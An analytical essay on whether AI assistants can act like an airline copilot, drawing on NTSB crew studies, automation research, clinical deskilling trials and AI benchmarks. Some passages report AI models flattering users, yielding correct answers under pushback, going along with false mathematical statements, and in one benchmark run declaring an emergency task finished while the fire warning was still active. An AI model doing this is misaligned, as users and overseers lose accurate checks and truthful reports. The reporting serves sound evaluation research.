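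Still, the errors that went unchallenged fit the deference explanation fairly well. The NTSB found 51 bad tactical decisions, and nobody challenged 28 of them. Of those 28, 20 were failures to act, such as not abandoning an unstable approach. A first officer may find these hard to challenge because the captain might still act in the next few seconds, so there is no obvious moment to speak. She may also worry that he'll take a question about his decision as a question about his authority. He would probably mind less if she told him he had forgotten a switch.

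In the full study, NTSB (1994) attributed 119 errors to first officers and classed 54 of them as failures to monitor or challenge. These figures make copilots look worse than they are, because when a first officer speaks up in time there is usually no accident, and the flight never enters the sample. They can't be used to estimate how often copilots miss things in general.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require crew resource management training, which the FAA later did, and to give crews simulator practice in challenging each other. It suggested that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake for the other pilot to catch. The NTSB acknowledged that this might teach bad habits but judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. Planting mistakes is also a good way to test AI assistants, and researchers now do this.

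### Why a second check can be worth little

If a pilot makes 1,000 errors and fails to notice 10% of them, 100 remain. If a second pilot misses 10% of those, ten errors get through, or 1% of the total.

This works only if the checker's lapses have little to do with the pilot's. If she tends to miss the same things he does, she might miss 60% of the errors he missed. Then 60 errors get through, or 6% of the total. That is still better than the 10% that would get through without her, but it is six times as many as get past the first crew.

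The checker could be just as skilled in the second case. She could miss 100 of the 1,000 errors in both, with only ten of her misses coinciding with the pilot's in the first case and 60 in the second. An examiner who tested her alone would see her catch 90% of the errors both times. So an AI assistant's accuracy score is rather weak evidence of its value as a check, which depends on how it does on the errors its user has already missed.

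Assistants are probably worse at catching the errors that their users would miss. Suppose an office worker believes that a supplier's contract ends in March, when it runs until June, and asks an assistant for a letter arranging the final payment. The assistant may well fix the worker's spelling, soften a rude sentence and correct the supplier's address, but the worker would probably have caught most of these on a second reading. The letter still gives the March date because the worker supplied it, and that is the error the worker needed a second person to catch.

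A first officer is in a better position because she heard the controller herself. An assistant could do the equivalent by working from the contract instead of the worker's account of it. Microsoft 365 Copilot can do this because it can search a customer's files. The worker could also ask when the contract ends without mentioning March. An assistant used this way should be closer to the first case than the second, although the worker has to doubt the date enough to ask about it.

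Human copilots aren't fully independent of their captains either, because both fly in the same fog, on the same short sleep, with much the same training. The 60% figure is only an illustration, not a measurement of any assistant or first officer.

### Will the assistant object?

Noticing an error doesn't help if the checker then goes along with it. AI assistants tend to agree with their users, which researchers call "sycophancy", and two papers from 2025 measured this tendency in situations that resemble the accidents above.

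Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, in *BrokenMath* (2025), used the NTSB's method of planting a mistake. They altered recent mathematics competition problems to make the statements false, then asked language models to prove them. A good colleague would reply that the statement is false. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, but it still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. If an assistant missed 29% of the errors its user had missed, about 3% of all errors would get through in the example above, a result between the two cases.

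Competition mathematics is a hard test, though, and a model may produce a bad proof because it couldn't tell that the statement was false, not because it was deferring to anyone. The error reaches the user either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A more capable model would recognize that the statement was false, but it might still defer to the user.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) put mathematical and medical questions to three leading models of the time and then disputed their answers. In about 15% of cases, the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The flight engineer at Tenerife did the same when he raised the right question and then accepted a confident reply. In about 44% of cases, however, the model moved from a wrong answer to a correct one, so giving way is often sensible.

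Companies have since replaced the models in both papers, and newer ones may well do better. But the incentive behind the problem remains, because developers still train assistants partly on people's approval, and people like to hear that they're right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users found it far too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A first officer whose job depended on a rating from each captain might behave similarly. Airlines instead use examiners, who can mark a first officer down for keeping quiet.

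An assistant has some advantages over a human copilot. It has no career to protect, and it isn't on its first day with a frightening captain, as many of the first officers in the 1994 study were. It will also list mistakes every time a user asks it to look for them, which a timid human can't be relied on to do.

A checker who objects to everything is also a bad checker. One of the pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues complained about systems that query everything the pilot does. Another, who had tried a prototype cockpit assistant, said that it did not think ahead and that he would have thrown a human copilot like that off the flight deck. These were four men's opinions, given before ChatGPT existed. But they wanted a colleague who stays quiet when the captain's odd decision is right and speaks up when it is wrong, which is difficult to do.

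### Twelve models as pilot monitoring

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Beihang University in China, tested 12 language models in the role of pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit during emergencies such as an engine failure, an electrical fire or landing gear that won't come down. The flying pilot gives one instruction at the start and then says nothing. The model reads the instruments, works the switches and signals when it has finished.

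Each model attempted each of the 73 tasks three times. To succeed, it had to meet all the goals taken from the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. If a model selected a dangerous setting, the simulator applied it without any warning, and the violation still counted even if the model put the switch back.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and the worst succeeded in 12.3%. These scores slightly understate how well the better models did, because most failures were incomplete jobs rather than disasters. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about 60 of its 219 runs, but in about 54 of those it achieved the critical goals and missed some other required step. It broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its runs.

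The results for consistency are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%). If its failures had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 38%, so it handles some tasks reliably and tends to get others wrong. But across the 12 models, nearly a third of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures. When a model left out a step, it had often carried out that step in another run of the same task. It is much harder for a captain to plan around a copilot who follows a procedure only some of the time than around one who doesn't know it at all.

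Some of the failures were simple monitoring failures. In one run, Alibaba's qwen3.7-max read a warning of an electrical fire and declared the job finished on the next turn, while the fire was still burning. Its written reasoning elsewhere described the same warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at the reasons four of the models gave for departing from the handbook. On some procedures, at least three of the four gave the same sort of reason, which was plausible as general knowledge but wrong for that aircraft. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the four, succeeded in only 40% of its runs on tasks from those procedures, compared with 80% on a comparison set. If AI models have picked up the same wrong ideas, they will miss some of the same errors, so a company that has one model review another will not get a fully independent check.

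The benchmark has several limits, and most of them may cause it to understate what AI models can do. Yuan and colleagues supplied no checklist or emergency procedures, so the models had to work from memory. Real pilots memorise only the most urgent steps and read the rest. The models might have scored much higher with the handbook. The benchmark covered two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44, but no airliners. Yuan and colleagues did not test any of Anthropic's Claude models or any model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

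In the benchmark, the flying pilot says nothing after the first instruction, so he never makes a mistake for the model to catch. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can carry out the monitoring pilot's procedures, but not whether it would challenge the captain. A version in which the flying pilot sometimes gives a wrong order, as the captain did at Charlotte, would be more informative about copilots.

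### Taking over when the captain cannot continue

An agent can keep working without its user, and Microsoft advertises that its Autopilot agents do so while the user sleeps. An aircraft's autopilot also keeps working when the pilot collapses, but a first officer asks whether the old plan still makes sense.

Suppose a manager falls seriously ill halfway through a negotiation with a supplier. Her AI agent may go on sending polite reminders about a deadline that her colleagues would have postponed. It could perhaps draft a useful handover note, but somebody else in the company has to decide what to do about the negotiation. The agent also has to find out that she is ill, and her silence is weak evidence of that if she told it to work alone.

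### Aviation's argument about the second pilot

Aircraft makers want to do without the second pilot for part of the flight. Airbus and Dassault approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about this in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The first step would be "extended minimum-crew operations", in which both pilots handle takeoff and landing but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Flying entirely with one pilot might come later.

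Forbes BiH lists the arguments in favour: little happens in the cruise, pilots are expensive and in short supply, and crews have been shrinking for decades. An airliner of the 1950s might have carried a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Machines replaced the last three, and flying kept getting safer.

This last argument is good, but it is weaker for the copilot, the fourth person, than for the other three. The navigator mainly supplied a position, which a machine can do. The copilot's most important job is to give a second opinion on whatever the captain is doing, including things that no designer thought of. The people who remained after the navigator left could still check each other, but removing the copilot leaves no other person to check the captain.

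EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. The centres reviewed earlier research, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in Airbus simulators. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. The main obstacles were cross-checking, detecting when the pilot is incapacitated, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, which can last up to 35 minutes.

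In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to during a medical emergency in the cabin. The crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The case shows what cross-checking is for, though one pilot in one simulator session can't show how common such mistakes are. Rutten and colleagues had found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking. They thought a machine might check some predictable tasks, but not all decisions.

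A second pilot is also surprisingly good at noticing when a colleague is unwell. Rutten and colleagues cite an older simulator study in which pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers knew of no single device that could detect every form of incapacitation. A colleague can spot an odd remark or a change in skin colour, and can then ask a question. In one of the experiments, 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, so a lone pilot could plausibly fall asleep.

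One result favoured the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of single-pilot flight. But the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so this mostly tested how two pilots handle a fire.

The manufacturers could also fairly object that the researchers judged a system they had not seen, though the manufacturers were partly responsible for this. Rutten and colleagues write repeatedly that they could not assess the planned cockpit aids because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. EASA limited its conclusion to current cockpit design and to what the research covered, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). It has not ruled out a better cockpit, and AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists some of what the agency wants first, including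 systems that manage workload and monitor the pilot's health. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

Supporters also claim that sleeping in turns would leave pilots less tired. Vereinigung Cockpit, the German pilots' union, replies that nobody has shown this, according to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*. Rutten and colleagues agreed that pilots would get more chances to rest, but could not tell whether they would end up better rested. They also expected little financial benefit unless regulators let crews work longer hours, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

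IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepts that automation can make flying safer when it supports two pilots, but objects to using it to replace one of them. Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but this argument doesn't depend on it. Qantas Flight 32 helps explain the objection. In 2010, an engine on this Airbus A380 exploded and debris cut hundreds of cables. The cockpit systems produced a flood of messages, including a suggestion to move fuel into damaged tanks, according to Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*. The crew ignored the bad advice and landed safely. An automated copilot that relied on the same broken sensors would have made the same mistakes as the cockpit systems.

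Some smaller jets do fly with one pilot. For years, the FAA gave exemptions that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two, but in September 2026 it announced that it would end them. Its review of 18 years of accidents found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations designed for one, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026).

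This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the copilot, because it was with other aircraft flown by one pilot, not with the same jets flown by two. The FAA also had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard in some accidents, and it found widespread breaches of the training conditions, including falsified records. Supporters of smaller crews could even cite the comparison in their favor, because the jets designed for one pilot did better. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, has since backed exploring another way to allow single-pilot flights in the older Citations. The FAA would approve a modification to the aircraft instead of exempting pilots from the rule.

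## Do the lessons of cockpit automation apply to AI assistants?

The lessons of cockpit automation apply in part. Research on it gives good reason to expect that people will follow an AI assistant's wrong advice, and some reason to expect that skilled people will lose skill by using one. Its warnings about monitoring a machine and taking over from it apply less well, because someone writing a report with an assistant can stop to work out what went wrong, while a pilot has to keep flying the plane.

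Sellen and Horvitz, the Microsoft researchers who made the fullest case for the copilot metaphor, draw four lessons from aviation. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they find it hard to take over when it does. They lose skills they no longer use. They also tend to accept the machine's output, which researchers call automation bias.

Sellen and Horvitz draw almost all their evidence for these lessons from autopilots, with some from industrial plants and cars. They bring up human copilots only when they mention Tenerife. Nadella explained "copilot" by contrasting it with "autopilot", yet the design advice published under the name "copilot" comes mostly from research on autopilots.

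Designers should learn from whatever machine their product resembles, and an assistant whose output a person has to check does resemble an autopilot in some ways. But these lessons come from the autopilot, so they depend very little on the copilot comparison and would apply equally to a product with another name. Each lesson also needs to be tested separately, because an autopilot does a narrow job in real time and usually sounds an alarm when it disengages, while an assistant does many jobs, mostly waits for its user, and gives wrong answers in the same tone as right ones.

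The reasoning behind the lessons comes largely from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. People therefore keep the hardest parts of the job but lose the easy parts that had kept them in practice.

### Watching for rare mistakes

An operator who watches a reliable machine sees almost nothing happen, so her attention drifts. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem because, as Bainbridge says, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Bainbridge also saw a deeper difficulty, which is that a company installs the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator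 can't follow them step by step, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The classic evidence on attention comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who worked for the Royal Air Force in the Second World War, studying why radar operators missed submarines. He had men watch for two hours as a pointer moved round a blank clock face, one small step per second. They had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once, which it did occasionally. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

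Bainbridge cites Mackworth to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The claim is a bit strong, since Mackworth's men still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps they were watching for at the end. It would be fairer to say that attention declines quickly and then settles at a level too low for a cockpit.

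The best-known evidence on AI assistants is a survey of 319 knowledge workers, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. The workers also described a shift from doing the work to overseeing it, spending more of their effort verifying and adapting what the AI produced.

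All of this is self-reported by workers who recalled their own examples and judged their own thinking, and nobody counted the errors they let through. The link with confidence may also partly reflect sensible behavior, because people who give an AI easy tasks have good reason to trust it and little need to think hard. Lee and colleagues point out that a worker who uses an AI's text unedited may have thought carefully before doing so.

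The lesson about vigilance carries over only in part. The half-hour limit doesn't apply to most office use, because a finished draft doesn't change and the user can read it the next morning. But rare errors are still hard to watch for. If one summary in five contains a serious error, a reader soon learns to look for errors, but if only one in 500 does, someone who reads two summaries each working day will go about a year between errors and would need unusual discipline to keep reading closely.

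Someone who checks an AI assistant's summaries may be better off with a more reliable assistant, even if she becomes less vigilant. Suppose one assistant makes errors in 20% of its summaries and she catches 80% of them, while another makes errors in 0.2% and she catches none. Errors then survive in 4% of the first assistant's summaries and 0.2% of the second's. Poor vigilance is mainly a problem when a single surviving error does serious harm, as it usually does in aviation but only sometimes does in an office.

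Sellen and Horvitz also mention that when autopilots were new, some specialists proposed avoiding the vigilance problem by having the computer watch the pilot instead. Spelling checkers already work this way. This arrangement is much closer to a human copilot's role as pilot monitoring, so on this point the copilot metaphor gives designers better guidance than the autopilot research does.

### Taking over when the machine fails

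People who control a process by hand have a mental picture of it, including what it is likely to do next. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has only been supervising has a much less detailed one. She has to take over when something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill than normal and probably has less.

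Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge's advice was that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

China Airlines Flight 006, Sellen and Horvitz's example, shows what happens when a fault stays hidden. In February 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered the pull and held the wings roughly level while the speed fell. The captain, concentrating on the engine and the speed, did not correct the pull with the rudder. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. Everyone survived. The NTSB blamed the captain's failure to monitor his flight instruments and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

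The autopilot failed obviously on Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected with an alarm. The sensors were giving usable readings again within about a minute. The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up and largely kept it there, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute, but the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

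So Bainbridge's advice is good but incomplete. The crew of Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot was off. They lacked a picture of what the aircraft was doing, and they had very little time to build one. (Two accidents can't show how often takeovers go wrong, of course. Pilots take over from autopilots every day and nobody investigates.)

There is much less evidence about people taking over from AI assistants. Some workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues said they found it hard to improve an AI's response in a field they did not know well. This is a kind of failed takeover, but it is self-reported and stems at least as much from never having known the field as from losing track of the work.

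Not understanding how a system works still seems likely to be a real problem for people who use AI assistants. A good programmer might let an assistant write most of a billing system over several months without ever properly reading the code. If the system then starts charging customers twice, she has to learn how it works before she can repair it. A colleague who had written it by hand would probably know where to look.

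But she can switch the billing system off. Bainbridge noted that when stopping a process is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to stop it automatically. The hard cases are processes that somebody has to stabilize rather than stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Most work with AI assistants is easy to stop. It is harder to stop when a doctor consults an assistant with the patient in the room, and stopping comes too late when a step can't be undone, such as an email already sent to the wrong client.

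This lesson also carries over only in part, because people using assistants still need to understand the work in progress but mostly don't need to act within seconds. Assistants are worse than autopilots at warning users when something goes wrong. An outage is obvious, and the user has to take over as the Flight 447 crew did, but with hours to think. A plausible wrong figure in a spreadsheet is more like the failing engine on Flight 006, because everything on the screen looks normal while the error spreads to other documents.

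### Losing skills that people once had

Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be experienced. Fine control of timing fades without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them a simulator if managers dismissed that idea.

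In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested the flying skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator by taking away different amounts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who had paid attention to the flight while the automation flew tended to retain more of these mental skills. The researchers measured performance directly, but they had no scores for the same pilots from before they flew automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill anyone had lost.

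If thinking skills fade faster than manual flying skills, AI assistants might erode skill more than autopilots do, since assistants mostly take over thinking. But the strongest measurements of skill loss from AI come from colonoscopy, which relies heavily on visual skill. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool marks suspicious spots on the live video.

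Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres then used it on some days and not on others. Among examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, and each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

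This change was measured in real patients, and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, although there were few in either period.

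A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had access to an AI tool during colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the period when they had the tool. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

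| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically clear. Their later figure of 36.3% was not clearly different from the starting point, and the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

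Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The fall in the Polish doctors' performance might therefore be temporary. If so, it seems less likely that they had lost skill than that they searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out.

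Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the tool enough to lose any skill, since it made no measurable difference to their results. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, where a lapse in searching might show up first. Its results for experienced doctors only just rule out a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

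Neither study involved general-purpose AI assistants, for which the evidence on people who already have the skill is weaker. The workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues mostly felt that AI reduced the effort of thinking, but less effort isn't the same as lost ability, and a one-time survey can't detect a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found evidence of harm from reliance only in single studies or studies with weak designs, and concludes that this evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

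This lesson probably carries over to AI assistants, but nobody knows how strongly. People forget what they don't practise, whether the machine is an autopilot or a chatbot. Whether the loss matters depends on what they still need the skill for. Few accountants still need long division. But a lawyer who stops drafting contracts may also get worse at spotting bad clauses, which is still her job when an AI copilot does the drafting. Airlines deal with this by sending pilots back to the simulator, where they diagnose faults introduced by instructors. Most offices that buy AI assistants have no comparable training.

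### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. People follow a machine's wrong instruction, or they fail to act because it gave no warning. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to do. Bainbridge gives another reason for over-reliance. If a company bought the machine because its judgment is better than the operator's, it isn't obvious whether the operator should trust the machine's judgment or their own when the two differ.

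Mosier, Skitka and colleagues measured both forms of automation bias in the late 1990s. In one simulator experiment, airline pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. In another experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task with or without an automated aid. When the aid did not flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Later experiments found that crews of two did no better than people working alone, possibly because both people were relying on the same machine.

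In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI assistant that cited medical sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant, and only one physician did worse. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers, while 23 right answers became wrong.

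When the physicians were initially right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time. This rate varied widely with whether they thought the sources supported the assistant's answer. They kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Trusting the sources was also generally reasonable, because the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who checked a question thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But when the assistant is wrong, a source that seems to support its answer can make the error more convincing.

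Chanda and colleagues' counts also show that the assistant and the physicians shared some mistakes. The assistant was wrong in about 9% of the cases that the physician had got right alone, and in about 20% of those that the physician had got wrong. The overlap was far from complete, so the assistant was still quite useful as a second opinion, though less so than its overall accuracy of about 87% would suggest.

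Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they also count cases in which the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold. They abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which specialists' adoption of a wrong AI answer did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. Harm was rare mainly because the model was wrong only 120 times, and the rate among those wrong answers was 10%.

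People can also trust an assistant too little. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Warning these physicians about automation bias would have addressed the wrong problem, because they were missing most of the benefit GPT-4 could have provided.

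Even so, this is the lesson that carries over most fully. Trained professionals make the same kind of error with assistants as with cockpit equipment, and researchers have measured it in both settings. The lesson may apply even more strongly to assistants. A pilot who gets a false fire warning can check the engine's temperature, which comes from a different sensor, but the physicians in Chanda's study were checking the assistant's answer against sources that the assistant had chosen.

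More time helps less than one might expect, since the physicians read the sources before they changed their minds. Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sellen and Horvitz recommend that systems show their confidence levels, which would help if those levels were accurate. They also recommend that designers study whether advice should come before or after the user makes a judgment. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

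### The "pilot in command mindset"

Pilots who write about AI tend to draw a simpler lesson. In Air Facts Journal (2023), a magazine for private pilots, one argues that aviation's overwhelming message is to keep a "pilot in command mindset", whether an autopilot is flying a Cessna or ChatGPT is writing a report. In that mindset, the human judges how things are going, makes the final decision and knows how to turn the machine off. He compares AI to a hardworking intern and advises users to learn its strengths and weaknesses, define its role, and "watch it like a hawk, especially early in its career", as a chief pilot would with a new copilot. He also warns against taking the analogy too far, because generative AI works very differently from an autopilot.

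His most useful suggestion comes from another pilot, Steve Green, who says a pilot should keep two pictures in mind, one of what the aeroplane is doing and one of what the automation is doing, and take control at once if they differ. An office worker can do something similar by writing down roughly what she expects before she asks the assistant. One reader of the article made a similar point about slide rules, which required engineers to estimate the size of an answer before they calculated it. This habit takes little effort and gives the user an independent estimate to check the answer against. It doesn't protect her completely, since Chanda's physicians had also committed to an answer first.

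The mindset works better as a rule about who makes decisions than as a way of noticing mistakes. Mackworth's volunteers were also trying to watch closely, but deciding to be vigilant does not keep a person vigilant for long.

The other weakness shows in the article's claim that both Boeing 737 Max crashes resulted from pilots giving too much authority to the automation. This is unfair to the pilots, especially those of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018. A faulty sensor caused a software function to push the nose down repeatedly, and the captain tried hard to stay in command, countering it more than 20 times. Boeing had not described the function in the pilots' manuals, and he didn't know what was pushing the nose down.

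## What changes when the person in charge has no training or licence?

An untrained user can't do much of the checking that a captain does. They may still be better off with an AI assistant than without one, but that depends almost entirely on how good the assistant is.

### What a pilot has to prove

An airline pilot in the United States normally needs 1,500 hours of flying to get the licence her job requires, though European airlines hire first officers with far fewer, after training designed for airline work. The American pilot also needs a type rating for the aircraft she flies and a medical certificate renewed at least once a year. If she hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, she has to practise before she carries passengers again.

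The airline also sends her back to the simulator, usually once or twice a year, where an examiner tests how she handles emergencies. In a standard exercise, an engine fails just as the aircraft becomes too fast to stop on the runway. She has to keep it straight, climb on the remaining power, work through the checklist and fly an approach by hand. If she fails the check, she doesn't fly passengers until she has retrained and passed.

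These requirements mainly ensure that a pilot supervising automation could fly the aircraft without it, and has seen it fail often enough in the simulator to have a good chance of recognising when it is wrong. They don't guarantee that she will. The crew of Air France Flight 447 were all qualified, but they didn't recognise that their aircraft had stalled.

In the terms for its consumer Copilot, Microsoft (2025) requires only that users meet a minimum age, usually 13 but 18 in some countries. It also tells them to "always use your judgment and check the information" before they act on it. A 13-year-old asking about medication therefore has a duty much like a captain's. People don't need a licence to read an encyclopedia either. These terms also don't normally apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers buy for staff they have presumably chosen for some competence.

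### Experts who are new to the tool

A pilot's licence shows that she can fly, and her type rating shows that she knows a particular type of aircraft. An AI user can have the equivalent of one without the other. A programmer with twenty years' experience who installs an assistant today has the licence but no type rating. A teenager who uses chatbots all day has something like a type rating, but if he asks one about a lump in his neck, he does so without medical training.

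The copilot comparison suits the programmer fairly well. She can see that a suggestion is wrong, throw it away, and do the work herself if the service goes down. But she may not know how much the tool is helping her.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

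The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, based on times they had reported themselves. The mistake is easy to make because developers don't normally do the same task with and without AI and compare the times.

These projects reviewed new code strictly, so the trial gives little reason to think that the developers were letting bad code through. Their expertise still worked as a check on the output, but it gave them much less knowledge of the tool, which is the kind of knowledge a type rating covers for an aircraft. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before the study.

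The slowdown is uncertain. Becker and colleagues put it between 2% and 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reanalysed the data using another method for small samples, found a range that just includes zero. But even if AI made no difference, the developers were wrong to think it had saved them a fifth of their time.

The slowdown is also poor evidence about today's tools. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards these figures as unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers increasingly refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.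 Among developers surveyed, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

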